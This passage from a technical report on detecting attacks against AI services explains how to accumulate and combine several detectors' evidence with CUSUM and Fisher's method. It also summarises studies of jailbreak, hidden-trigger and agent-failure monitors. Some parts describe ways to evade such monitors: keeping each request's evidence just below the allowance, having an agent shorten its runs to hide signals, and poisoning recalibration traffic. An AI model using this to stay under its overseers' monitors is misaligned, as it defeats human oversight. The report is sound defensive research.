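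With an allowance of 0, the total also has no tendency to fall on ordinary text. Siegmund's formula then gives a run length that grows only with the square of b, and long harmless prompts are more likely to cross the threshold than short ones. If the attacks in the benchmark were longer than the harmless prompts, part of the gain could come from length. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found even higher F1 scores with an allowance of −0.5, which makes the total rise on average text. They acknowledge that CUSUM isn't normally used this way, and they don't claim their method is optimal, because entropy isn't a likelihood ratio and neighbouring tokens aren't independent.

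*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) accumulates evidence over the turns of a conversation, which is closer to the problem of an entity with many requests. It targets jailbreaks that lead a model towards harmful content step by step. A small network scores the risk of each turn from the model's internal state, and a CUSUM adds up the scores. When the total is high but still below the threshold, a second network simulates how the conversation might continue with an attacker and with a harmless user. A large difference between the two simulations triggers an early alarm.

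On three benchmarks, the alarm came on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model first complied. For the best of the eight baselines, a retrained model called TARS, the lead was 0.31 to 0.55 turns. The five baselines that classify each turn separately raised the alarm, on average, after the model had complied. Yan and colleagues then removed the components one at a time to see what each contributed.

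| Version | Attacks caught | False alarms | Turns before compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |
| Without simulated futures | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 |

They conclude that CUSUM is essential for suppressing false alarms. But the version without it also caught more attacks and caught them earlier, as a lower threshold would. If both versions had been compared at a 7.9% false-alarm rate, either might have done better. The early warning depends mainly on the simulated futures. Their allowance is the average score of harmless turns, so this CUSUM doesn't drift down on harmless conversations either. That matters little in conversations of about five turns, but the false-alarm rate would probably rise in much longer ones.

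*STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) looks for hidden triggers in a prompt that lead a model to reason its way to a wrong answer. It scores each token of the reasoning by comparing the token's probability with and without the prompt. Planted reasoning scores high because it is very improbable without the prompt that caused it. Harmless reasoning also gets positive scores, because any prompt makes its own answer more probable, so the method subtracts an allowance of 2 from each token's score.

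On two 8-billion-parameter models, the AUC was at least 0.988 in all 30 tests. On a 70-billion-parameter model, a baseline that checks the reasoning for consistency had the higher AUC in 8 of 15 tests. The fixed threshold of 8.5 also transferred poorly. In one test on Qwen3 8B, the AUC was 0.9997 but the F1 was only 0.61, even though a better threshold would have caught every attack with 5% false alarms. Park and colleagues' main results don't include a version without CUSUM, so the high AUC may come more from the probability comparison than from accumulation.

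Itkin's study of hallucinations comes closest to a matched comparison. It measures how many tokens pass between the start of a false statement and the alarm, with every detector set to one false alarm per 100 correct tokens. A linear classifier that judged each token separately took 30.8 tokens, and a recurrent network whose outputs fed a CUSUM took 11.5. Most of the reduction came from better scores. Replacing the linear classifier with a nonlinear one saved 12.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM to the nonlinear classifier saved another 4.5 (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 7.1).

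These delays count only the hallucinations each detector caught, which was 24% for the fastest detector and 40% for the nonlinear classifier without CUSUM. When Itkin counted each miss as the longest possible delay, all the realistic detectors had delays between 56 and 66 tokens. One CUSUM used a poor model of the data, which treated the 33 features as independent and normally distributed. Even among the hallucinations it caught, its delay was about 41 tokens, longer than that of the linear classifier, which did not accumulate evidence.

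## Feeding the Fisher statistic into a CUSUM

Fisher's method combines all the detectors' results for a single request, while CUSUM as described so far accumulates one detector's results over many requests. The two are easy to combine because Fisher's method produces one number per request, which is the input CUSUM takes. A fused CUSUM adds up an entity's Fisher statistics across requests.

### The algorithm

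The software keeps a running total S for each entity, starting at 0. For every request from that entity, it takes these steps:

1. Run all K detectors and convert each score to a p-value with the calibration set.
2. Combine the p-values into the request's Fisher statistic, F_t.
3. Update the total: S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + F_t − b), where b is the allowance.
4. Add each detector's −2 ln p to that detector's own record, and clear all the records if the total has returned to zero.
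5. If S_t has reached the threshold h, raise an alarm, pass the records to the reviewer, and set the total and the records to zero.

The table follows one entity through ten requests, with five detectors, b = 16 and h = 43. The attack begins with the fourth request.

| Request | Fisher statistic | Minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | −7.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 17.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 11.2 | −4.8 | 0 |
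| 4 | 22.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 20.1 | 4.1 | 10.8 |
| 6 | 31.4 | 15.4 | 26.2 |
| 7 | 14.6 | −1.4 | 24.8 |
| 8 | 25.3 | 9.3 | 34.1 |
| 9 | 19.2 | 3.2 | 37.3 |
| 10 | 24.9 | 8.9 | 46.2 (alarm) |

Fisher's method with its 1% threshold of 23.2 would have flagged three of these requests, but it would also flag about 1,000 harmless requests a day. This CUSUM raises fewer than one false alarm every ten days, as calculated below. To raise only one false alarm per million harmless requests, Fisher's method on single requests would need a threshold of 46.9, which is above the table's highest value of 31.4.

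The reviewer can use the records to see which detectors the evidence came from. The seven attack requests have a combined Fisher statistic of 158.2. A detector with no unusual results would have contributed about 14, or 2 per request. If each detector contributed about 32, the requests were slightly suspicious on all of them. If the perplexity test contributed 102 and the others 14 each, the reviewer should look for encoded text or a fault in the perplexity test.

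Resetting the total to zero after an alarm stops the same evidence from raising a second one. Without the reset, the total would stay near or above the threshold, and the next few requests would probably trigger alarms too. An attacker who continues after the reset will trigger a new alarm within about seven or eight more requests.

### Choosing the allowance

On harmless traffic, F_t has a chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom, so it averages 2K. The allowance b has to be larger than that. With five detectors and b = 9, the total would rise by an average of 1 per harmless request, and every entity that sent enough requests would eventually trigger an alarm.

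The allowance also determines how low a p-value must be to count as suspicious. *Standard meta-analysis methods are not robust* (2021) cites Elston's observation that any p-value below 0.37 pushes Fisher's method towards significance. This happens because −2 ln p exceeds 2, its average in the harmless case, when p is below 1/e, or 0.37. With an allowance of b = 16, each of the five detectors must contribute 3.2 on average to keep the running total steady, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.20.

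Engineers have used almost the same rule to protect industrial plants. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) describes a controller that predicts each sensor reading and compares it with the reading it receives. The controller squares and scales the differences and sums them across the sensors, which gives a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom per sensor. A CUSUM then accumulates this sum over time. With ten sensors in normal operation, the CUSUM's input has the same distribution as the Fisher statistic of five detectors on harmless requests.

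Tunga and colleagues also require the allowance to be at least the mean, but they recommend a value close to it, which would be b = 10 in the running example. With that value, the total would no longer tend to fall on harmless traffic, so a run length of a million requests would need a threshold of about 4,470. Detection would be very slow, because the example's attack would take about 360 requests to reach that threshold.

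Their recommendation comes from a different aim, measuring how much damage an attacker can do without ever setting off an alarm. Under a CUSUM, an attacker who knows the system can keep the statistic at the allowance b on every measurement without raising the total, so a lower b leaves less room for hidden damage. A detector that judges each measurement separately leaves more room than a CUSUM. In the running example, an attacker could hold the Fisher statistic just under 46.9 on every request under a single-request rule, but only at about 16 under the fused CUSUM.

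Their paper proposes adding up the chi-squared values in a sliding window. The sum is also chi-squared, so the operator can calculate the exact threshold for each window. For seven requests and five detectors, the sum has 70 degrees of freedom and exceeds about 142 in one harmless window in a million. Seven attack requests in the running example have an average sum of 156, so the window works well here, but a fixed length has the drawbacks described in the previous section.

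### The guarantee on false alarms

An operator can choose h with a simple formula. The first step is to find the positive number θ for which e^(θ(F_t − b)) averages exactly 1 on harmless traffic. For a chi-squared variable with 2K degrees of freedom, e^(θF) has mean (1 − 2θ)^(−K) when θ is below 1/2. Setting (1 − 2θ)^(−K) × e^(−θb) equal to 1 and taking logarithms gives

−K ln(1 − 2θ) = θb

This has a positive solution whenever b is above 2K. The average run length is then at least e^(θh).

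The proof uses a second quantity, R, which starts at 0 and follows the rule

R_t = (1 + R_(t−1)) × e^(θ(F_t − b))

Multiplying this out shows that R_t is a sum with one term for each possible starting point of the attack. Each term is the product of the factors e^(θ(F − b)) from that starting point to the present. When S_t is positive, e^(θS_t) is the largest of these terms, so R_t is at least e^(θS_t). At a false alarm, S_t is at least h, so R_t is at least e^(θh).

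On harmless traffic, however, R rises by an average of only 1 per request, because the new factor averages 1 and doesn't depend on earlier requests. R therefore needs at least e^(θh) requests on average to reach e^(θh). This proof assumes independent detectors, independent requests and exact p-values.

*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* uses this argument for a CUSUM that estimates the attack's strength from recent data. Halme, Poor and Koivunen (2026) give the same type of bound in *Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* for a CUSUM that predicts each new observation from windows of several lengths. *Online Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2020) also finds its exponent by requiring the exponential of each step to average 1.

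With K = 5 and b = 16, θ is 0.321, so h = ln(1,000,000) / 0.321, or about 43, guarantees a run length of a million requests.

The proof also shows that the expected number of false alarms in n harmless requests is at most n / e^(θh), even if the requests come from many entities with separate totals. At 100,000 requests a day, the service in the running example would therefore average at most one false alarm every ten days. A session of 50 harmless requests would have at most a 0.005% chance of a false alarm.

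*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) mentions a stricter criterion that limits the probability of any false alarm over an endless stream. A fused CUSUM can't meet it, because its total will eventually cross any threshold by chance. A running product of the factors e^(θ(F − b)) that never resets can meet it, because the probability that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α. But the product would shrink during a long harmless history, as a CUSUM would without the reset at zero.

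The formula underestimates the run length between false alarms. *Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Settings* (Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang, 2018) studies the version with one detector, which adds log(α/p) at each step for a chosen level α. It proves the corresponding bound and compares it with simulations. At α = 0.2, equivalent to an allowance of 3.2 for each detector on Fisher's scale, the true run length was about ten times the bound. For five detectors with b = 16, direct calculation gives a true run length of 7.6 times the bound. A threshold of 43 therefore gives about 7.6 million requests between false alarms, and a threshold of 36.7 is enough for one million.

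### Which attack the allowance suits

We can also use θ to identify the attack that the rule detects best. Fisher's method is best suited to attacks whose p-values have a density proportional to p^(a − 1). When a = 1 − 2θ, the log-likelihood ratio for such an attack is exactly θ(F_t − b). The fused CUSUM is then an ordinary CUSUM of log-likelihood ratios, so Moustakides's optimality theorem applies to it. With b = 16, a is 0.358, and the Fisher statistic averages 27.9 under the matching attack.

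The attack in the running example is weaker. Its Fisher statistic averages 22.3, so the total rises by about 6.3 per request. The next table shows how the allowance affects the delay when the formula sets every threshold to guarantee a run length of a million.

| Allowance b | θ | Threshold h | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.157 | 88 | 9.3 requests |
| 14 | 0.256 | 54 | 7.3 |
| 16 | 0.321 | 43 | 7.7 |
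| 18 | 0.366 | 38 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 0.398 | 35 | 14 |

Any allowance between 14 and 16 works well. A lower allowance makes the total rise quickly during an attack but requires a high threshold, because the total also climbs higher on harmless traffic. A higher allowance subtracts most of the evidence of the attack.

### A comparison at one false alarm per million requests

The next table compares the fused CUSUM with rules that judge each request separately, all with an average run length of one million requests. The thresholds are 5.07 on each score for any-fires, 1.53 for all-fire, 46.9 for the Fisher statistic of a single request, and 36.7 for the fused CUSUM with b = 16. The last column covers a single-request attack that raises one detector's score by 5.

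| Rule | Mean delay if all five scores rise by 1 | Mean delay if one score rises by 3 | Chance of catching a single request with one score raised by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-fires | 8,500 requests | 52 requests | 47% |
| All-fire | 420 | 68,000 | 0.002% |
| Fisher, each request alone | 250 | 200 | 23% |
| Fused CUSUM | 6.7 | 6.9 | 11% |

The fused CUSUM detects the running example's attack more than a thousand times as fast as any-fires and about 60 times as fast as all-fire. Fisher's method without accumulation is 34 times as fast as any-fires, and accumulation speeds it up by a further factor of 37.

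These ratios depend on how rare false alarms have to be. At one false alarm per million requests, each single-request rule needs a threshold that this weak attack hardly ever reaches. At one per hundred, any-fires would catch 14% of the attack requests, so it would need an average of seven to raise an alarm. A CUSUM therefore gains most over the single-request rules when the operator can tolerate very few false alarms.

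The comparison also favours the fused CUSUM because the attack is persistent and all five detectors respond to it. If only one detector responds and its score rises by 3, the advantage over any-fires shrinks to a factor of about eight. The advantage remains substantial because one large contribution raises the Fisher statistic about as much as five small ones. The statistic averages 22.1 when one detector responds and 22.3 when all five do.

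If one detector's score rises by only 1, the fused CUSUM fails, taking several thousand requests to raise an alarm. The Fisher statistic then averages 12.5, below the allowance of 16, so the total tends to fall throughout the attack.

Accumulation is a disadvantage against an attack that needs only one request. Starting from zero, the fused CUSUM raises an alarm on a single request only if that request's Fisher statistic is at least 52.7, compared with 46.9 for Fisher's method alone. Any-fires is the best of the four rules for this kind of attack. An operator who expects both kinds of attack can run any-fires alongside the fused CUSUM, each with a run length of two million. This raises the CUSUM's delay in the first column from 6.7 to 7.0 requests and keeps a 42% chance of catching the single-request attack.

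These figures assume exact p-values. If p-values are instead measured from harmless calibration examples, any-fires needs about five million examples to recognise a p-value of 0.0000002, while the fused CUSUM can work with 1,000. Using 1,000 examples limits each detector's contribution to 13.8, which hardly affects the delay for an attack that raises all five scores by 1. When only one score rises by 3, that score's detector would often contribute more than 13.8, so the limit increases the delay from about 7 requests to about 12.

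The fused CUSUM detects attacks quickly because it adds logarithms. Nguyen and Wang instead combine p-values over time by taking a weighted average and multiplying it by a correction factor. This is valid even if the p-values depend on one another in an unknown way. But a typical request in the running example's attack has a combined p-value of about 0.014, and averaging a thousand of these still gives about 0.014, far from the one in a million needed here.

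### Fusing first or accumulating first

The operator could instead keep a separate CUSUM for each detector and then combine the totals. Statisticians have studied this choice for sensor networks, where an event may affect some or all of the sensors.

The simplest rule applies any-fires to accumulated evidence, raising an alarm when any detector's CUSUM reaches its threshold. Fellouris and Sokolov (2014), in *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection*, report that this rule has a strong optimality property when the attack affects exactly one detector, but is very inefficient when it affects many. They also show that some reasonable-looking choices of unequal thresholds can destroy the property.

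Tartakovsky and Veeravalli proposed fusing the detectors first, by adding their log-likelihood ratios for each request and feeding the sum into one CUSUM. If the operator knows the attack and every detector responds to it, no rule detects it faster. But Xie and Siegmund, in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* (2012), point out that unaffected detectors tend to contribute negative evidence, which cancels evidence from the affected ones.

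The table compares both rules with the fused CUSUM, again at a run length of one million. The separate CUSUMs and the rule of Tartakovsky and Veeravalli use the log-likelihood ratio for a rise of 1.

| Rule | All five scores rise by 1 | One score rises by 3 | One score rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-likelihood ratios, then CUSUM | 5.6 requests | 20 requests | thousands |
| Fused CUSUM (Fisher) | 6.7 | 6.9 | thousands |
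| Separate CUSUMs, any alarm | 17 | 6.0 | 27 |

A CUSUM on Fisher's statistic takes about one request longer than a CUSUM on the sum of log-likelihood ratios to detect the attack that suits the sum, but it is nearly three times as fast when one score rises by 3. With Fisher's statistic, a single detector can lower the fused total by at most 3.2 per request, which is its share of the allowance, whereas log-likelihood ratios have no such limit.

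Only the separate CUSUMs find a weak signal in one detector within a reasonable time. This matters when an attacker evades most of the detectors and the remaining one barely responds.

Mei proposed another way to accumulate first, which is to add the separate CUSUMs and compare the sum with a threshold. Fellouris and Sokolov report that this rule is asymptotically optimal whichever detectors the attack affects, meaning that the extra delay from not knowing the affected detectors in advance becomes small relative to the total delay as false alarms become rarer. In Mei's simulations, the rule did better than the any-alarm rule unless the attack affected very few sensors.

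Adding the totals also suits attacks that affect different detectors at different times. Suppose an agent reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction. The prompt classifier gives the page a p-value of 0.0005, but the tool-call check responds only when the agent acts on the instruction three steps later. The classifier's score of 3.29 raises its own CUSUM to 2.8, which falls to about 1.3 after three average harmless scores. In the fused CUSUM, the same score raises the total to about 7.2 if the other detectors are average. But each harmless request lowers that total by 6, so it reaches zero after two requests, before the tool-call check responds. Fusing first works best when the detectors respond to the same requests.

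When all affected detectors do start to respond at the same time, Mei's rule is less efficient because it doesn't use that fact. Xie and Siegmund developed a rule for this case, aimed at changes that affect a few streams out of many. They assume that the attack affects each detector with some probability π. For every possible starting time, the rule takes the log evidence ℓ that each detector has gathered since then, with negative values counted as zero, and adds up

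ln(1 − π + π e^ℓ)

With π = 0.1, a detector with ℓ = 0.5 adds only 0.06, while one with ℓ = 6 adds 3.7. The formula therefore removes nearly all the noise from unaffected detectors and keeps most of the evidence from the others. It also estimates the size of the change from the data, so the operator doesn't have to know how much an attack will raise the scores. It takes more computation, because the software has to keep recent scores and reconsider possible starting times at each request.

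Fellouris and Sokolov prove a stronger property than Mei's for a version of this rule that assumes known attack distributions. The rule's extra delay stays below a fixed number of requests however rare false alarms become. This holds for any choice of π, so a poor guess does limited harm. The mixture rule is much more useful with fifty detectors, of which a typical attack affects two or three, than with five. With only five, it may not be worth the added complexity, and an operator could simply run the fused CUSUM and the separate CUSUMs side by side.

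Separate CUSUMs are comparable only if they have similar distributions on harmless traffic. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) uses eight CUSUMs whose harmless distributions differ, and rescales each one by an estimate of its distribution before combining them. An operator can avoid this problem by converting scores to p-values before computing the CUSUMs.

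*Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (2012) converts each stream's CUSUM total to a p-value, the probability that a harmless stream would have a total at least as high. It then flags streams so that the expected share of false alarms among those flagged stays below a set limit. A service could use this method to rank thousands of accounts once a day, with one fused CUSUM per account.

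### The nearest published tests

A brief search of preprints found no test comparing a fused CUSUM with any-fires and all-fire rules on AI traffic, so the large ratios above are supported only by calculation.

The closest experiment is on accidental failures by AI agents. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) monitored an agent that operates a desktop computer through its screen. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and claimed success on 64 of those 71. The monitor combines six signals at each step, including the number of tokens the agent writes, phrases such as "going in circles" in its reasoning, and how much the next screen differs from a prediction. It standardises the signals, adds them up and feeds the sum into a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5. Like a CUSUM on Fisher's statistic, this method fuses the signals first, but it uses a sum of scores instead.

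Kumar and colleagues compared the monitor with a CUSUM on the token count alone and with an alarm that goes off after a fixed number of steps. They used the same procedure to limit the share of successful runs that raise an alarm.

| Limit on false alarms per successful run | Six signals, CUSUM | Token count, CUSUM | Fixed number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% of failures caught | 27% | 18% |
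| 10% | 41% | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 56% | 38% | 47% |

The six signals did better at the two looser limits but not at the strictest one, which matters most for a service with few attacks. With 71 failures, the seven-point lead at 10% is about five runs. But the comparison slightly disadvantages the fused monitor, because its results come from held-out data and the other two rules' results do not.

More signals did not always help. In a separate analysis of completed runs, combining eight signals gave an AUC of 0.828, and adding six more reduced it to 0.811. The token count alone had an AUC of 0.802, which was not statistically significantly different from the AUC of the eight-signal combination.

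The experiment tests whether several accumulated signals are better than one. It doesn't include a rule that raises an alarm when any or all of the signals cross a threshold at a single step, so it can't show how much accumulation contributed. The agent also wasn't trying to avoid detection. Kumar and colleagues note that an agent with a reason to hide could easily suppress several of the signals, for example by keeping its runs short.

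*Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) provides evidence on accumulation itself. It tries to recognise ships' radio transmitters by small peculiarities in their signals and to raise an alarm when an unknown transmitter appears. Each trial consists of 50 bursts. With thresholds set so that 5% of genuine trials raised an alarm, testing each burst separately detected 65.9% of the unknown transmitters, and a CUSUM detected 85.3%. Both rules used a single distance measure, so the 19.4-point gain came from accumulation without any fusion. The gain is far smaller than the ratios in the running example would suggest, partly because a false-alarm rate of 5% per trial is a much looser limit than one alarm per million requests.

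## When the promised false-alarm rate fails

The fused CUSUM's guarantee of a million harmless requests between false alarms assumes independent detectors, independent requests and exact p-values. It also assumes that harmless traffic has not changed since the operator collected the calibration set. A real service will violate all of these assumptions to some degree, and even moderate violations can make false alarms a thousand times as frequent.

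### Detectors that duplicate one another

Suppose the running example's five detectors are copies of one model. All five p-values are then the same number p, but Fisher's method counts them as five independent pieces of evidence, giving a statistic of −10 ln p. This reaches the 1% threshold of 23.2 whenever p is at most 0.098, so the false-alarm rate is 9.8% instead of 1%.

The CUSUM adds up this error over successive requests. With b = 16 and h = 43, the exponent θ in the guarantee falls from 0.321 to 0.064, and the guaranteed run length e^(θh) falls from a million requests to 16. The 16 is a lower bound; the true run length, calculated directly, is about 150 requests, which still means about 670 false alarms a day.

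A correction by the statistician Morton Brown covers the cases between independence and copying. Correlation leaves the mean of Fisher's statistic at 2K but raises its variance to

V = 4K + 2 × (sum over all pairs of detectors of the covariance between their −2 ln p terms)

Brown treats the statistic as c times a chi-squared variable with f degrees of freedom, where c = V/(4K) and f = 8K²/V. For independent detectors, c is 1 and f is 2K. For copies, c is K and f is 2, and the result is exact. In a fused CUSUM, the same approximation divides θ by c, so the threshold h must be c times as high to keep the same run length.

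The table applies this to five detectors with normally distributed scores and the same correlation between every pair. The two middle rows are approximate.

| Correlation between scores | c | False-alarm rate at a threshold of 23.2 | Lower bound on run length at h = 43 | h needed for a million requests | Most attack requests any rule can catch at a true 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1,000,000 | 43 | 46% |
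| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3% | 3,700 | 72 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 6% | 135 | 121 | 15% |
| 1 | 5 | 9.8% | 16 | 215 | 9% |

The last column shows the loss in detection. Correlated detectors carry less information than independent ones, so even the best rule catches fewer attacks when the false-alarm rate is actually 1%. In the CUSUM, the higher threshold delays detection. With five copies and h = 215, detection takes roughly 35 requests instead of about eight.

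For a 1% threshold on single requests, the operator can use the 99th percentile of Fisher's statistic on the calibration set instead of Brown's formula. This threshold accounts for any correlation between detectors. Brown's correction is more useful for false-alarm rates too low to estimate from the calibration set. At those rates, it assumes that the tail of the distribution has a chi-squared shape, which the operator can't check with that set.

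### Correlations measured between safeguards

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested five checks on the actions that AI agents propose, such as shell commands. One check was a set of 174 text patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. They missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. Misses shared by the patterns and one judge made up 1.3% of the actions, close to the expected 1.4%. When Yang counted referrals to a human as misses, the median correlation between misses was 0.43 for pairs of judges and 0.014 for the patterns paired with a judge.

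Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked seven safeguards around the model Vicuna-7B separately, trying to elicit the same 100 harmful behaviours each time. One safeguard, a guard model, blocked almost everything. Among the other six, the correlation between successful attacks ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 across pairs of safeguards. Correlations this high can arise without a shared weakness, because some behaviours are easier to elicit than others. Two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62. After adjusting for how easy each behaviour was to elicit, the average correlation between safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171. Yang also found that difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the correlation between judges, depending on the method.

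Harmless requests probably differ in a similar way. A chemist's question about explosives may score high on every detector, whatever each one measures. But the correlations above all concern misses, and a false-alarm guarantee depends on how scores vary together on harmless requests. The OpenVLA counts in the robot-arm study by Liu and colleagues imply a correlation of about 0.32 between the two components' false alarms, although this estimate rests on only six runs in which both fired.

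Brown's correction requires the correlation measured on the operator's own harmless traffic, so published values are only a rough guide. Yang's results suggest that a text-pattern check and a language model would overlap less than two language models would.

### Requests from the same account

Successive requests from one account resemble each other, which can make a CUSUM raise far more false alarms than promised, even when every p-value is correct on average. Suppose harmless scores in the running example still follow N(0,1) across the whole service, but a fifth of their variance comes from lasting differences between accounts that affect all five detectors alike. The average score is then above 1 for about 1.3% of harmless accounts. Such an account looks like the running example's attack to the CUSUM, which raises an alarm about every nine requests. If all accounts send equal numbers of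 requests, these accounts alone cause more than 140 false alarms a day, compared with the guaranteed maximum of one every ten days.

The remedy is to replay whole harmless sessions. The operator runs the CUSUM over each recorded session, notes the highest total it reaches, and sets h near the top of those maxima. The maxima already reflect any dependence between requests or detectors within a session, so the sessions only have to be independent of each other and representative of later ones.

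*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses this procedure to stop AI agents that are heading for a wrong answer. A second model, called a verifier, scores each step of the agent's work. E-valuator uses some of the calibration runs to estimate how many times more probable the scores so far are in a failed run than in a successful one, and this ratio is its running evidence. It then sets the alarm threshold from the highest ratio reached in each of the remaining successful calibration runs. With confidence 1 − δ, at most a fraction α of future successful runs will ever raise an alarm.

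The procedure requires at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) successful runs. With 95% confidence, that is 299 runs for a 1% limit and about 60,000 for the 0.005% per session from the independent-case formula. At 50 requests per session, the operator in the running example would need 30 days of entirely harmless traffic.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets with two tool-using agents and a reasoning model. The table gives the HotpotQA results with a 40% limit on false alarms. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts.

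| Method | Failed runs caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score with no calibration | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio with a theoretical threshold | 84% | 41% |
| Estimated ratio with a replayed threshold (E-valuator) | 78% | 31% |
| Verifier's score with a replayed threshold | 36% | 12% |

The theoretical threshold is 1/α, as for the product without resets in the previous section. It comes from Ville's inequality, which covers any non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and never rises on average, whatever has happened so far. This threshold would keep the false-alarm rate at or below α without calibration if the probability ratios were exact. With estimated ratios, the rate slightly exceeded α here, and the threshold also failed on a set of mathematics problems.

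The last two rows both stay under the limit, but their false-alarm rates differ, so some of E-valuator's advantage may come from flagging more runs of every kind. A 40% limit is far looser than an attack monitor could accept, and the failures were ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. The experiment supports the method of setting the threshold more than it supports any particular detection rate.

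### Harmless traffic that changes

A threshold set using last month's sessions can be wrong this month. Suppose a change in the service's users raises the average Fisher statistic on harmless requests from 10 to 12 without changing the shape of its distribution. The guaranteed run length at h = 43 then falls from a million requests to about 3,400.

The ship-radio study, *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, measured this kind of decay. The previous section's comparison of CUSUM with a single-burst test used thresholds fitted to the later traffic. When the researchers instead set the CUSUM threshold for 5% false alarms on the original recordings and reused it at least ten days later, 20.9% of genuine trials raised an alarm, because genuine ships now scored higher. The scores still separated genuine from non-genuine trials almost as well as before, with an AUC of 0.956, compared with 0.967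 for the same models on the original recordings.

The study also compared the formula's guaranteed run length (the number of bursts between false alarms) with the measured run length. At a threshold of 11.4, the guaranteed run length was 21,000 bursts, but the measured one was about 108. At a threshold of 38.7, the guaranteed run length was more than 10^14 bursts, but the measured one was about 433.

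The second result suggests that a few ships had moved persistently away from their original recordings, like the unusual accounts described above. With exact p-values, −ln p averages 1 on genuine traffic, but it averaged 1.61 in the later recordings. If every burst had drifted independently to this extent, the run-length formula would still give a run length of more than 600,000 bursts at the higher threshold, but the measured run length was 433.

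The average of −ln p is a useful warning sign. In the running example, the operator can compute the mean Fisher statistic over each day's traffic and compare it with 10. Over 100,000 independent requests, chance moves this mean by only about 0.014, and ten attack requests add about 0.001. The operator could clearly see a rise to 12 within minutes.

Recalibrating on recent traffic corrects the threshold. The ship-radio study reset it using the first quarter of the later recordings from known ships, which took 4.7 hours to collect. In the remaining traffic, false alarms fell to 5.3% on average, and the detector caught 88.8% of unknown transmitters. With the new threshold, which averaged about 37, the median detected transmitter took 16 bursts to raise an alarm, compared with 6 at a threshold of 11.4. The false-alarm rate also varied from 3.0% to 9.2% across five separately trained models.

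Recalibration also creates a security risk. The study's rule treats a transmission as genuine if it claims a known ship's identity, so an attacker who claims one while transmitting during the collection period raises the threshold. An AI service that sets its thresholds from recent unlabelled requests has the same weakness.

The false-alarm rate can depend as much on the mix of harmless requests as on their date. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each adjustable safeguard to block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions, but that rate did not hold on other collections of harmless prompts. The full stack of seven safeguards refused 83% of a set of harmless test prompts that resembled harmful ones. The rate predicted by combining the safeguards' separate results was 60%. One likely reason for the gap is that some safeguards alter the prompt before it reaches later ones.

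### Calibration sets with too few independent examples

A detector computes all its p-values from one calibration set, so an unlucky set shifts every later p-value in the same direction, and a CUSUM adds up the errors. This does little harm in the running example, because the 1 added in the p-value formula makes p-values slightly too large. With 1,000 independent examples, direct calculation shows that this margin preserves the million-request guarantee even if the set is two standard deviations worse than average.

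The risk is much greater when a large calibration set contains few independent examples. A thousand requests from 20 accounts give little information about how accounts differ. One example is *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026), which monitors a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, during further training and tries to raise an alarm when the training damages it. The study tracks five statistics of the model's internal representations, such as how many directions they spread over. Some damage raises these statistics and some lowers them, so the study runs two CUSUMs on each statistic, one for increases and one for decreases.

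The ten CUSUMs form an any-fires rule. Wang limits its false-alarm rate with a union bound, since the chance of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of the ten separate chances. To keep the total at or below 5% over a fixed period, each CUSUM can have at most a 0.5% chance of a false alarm. The 5% limit holds however the ten depend on one another, provided that each one meets its own limit.

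Wang had only three healthy training runs, too few to confirm a false-alarm limit of 0.5%. Each test used two runs to set the thresholds and the third as a check. With two runs, the observed share of false alarms can only be 0, one half or 1. The monitor raised a false alarm on the held-out healthy run in all three tests, at steps 60, 460 and 450 of 600. This happened despite seemingly very cautious thresholds of 12 to 20 standard deviations, because the runs' typical values differed from each other by more than each run varied around its own.

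Confirming a 0.5% false-alarm limit with 95% confidence would take 598 healthy runs, by the formula used in E-valuator. Each run took 9 to 13 minutes on one graphics card, so all 598 would take roughly 90 to 130 hours. Measuring each run relative to its own starting point takes less time, but Wang found that it removed only one of the three false alarms. The monitor detected all the damaging runs within 60 steps, but a simple check of the model's prediction error on held-out text was usually at least as quick and raised no false alarms.

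The union bound adds little detection delay. An operator with five CUSUMs on log-likelihood ratios has to raise each threshold by ln 5, or about 1.6. An attack that raises one detector's score by 1 adds 0.5 per request to that detector's CUSUM, so the delay grows by about three requests. If the detectors overlap heavily, the system will raise fewer false alarms than the operator intended to allow. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* makes this point about searches over many statistics, and notes that repeating the whole search on data with no change accounts for the dependence. An operator can do the same by replaying sessions through all five CUSUMs at once.

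### E-values

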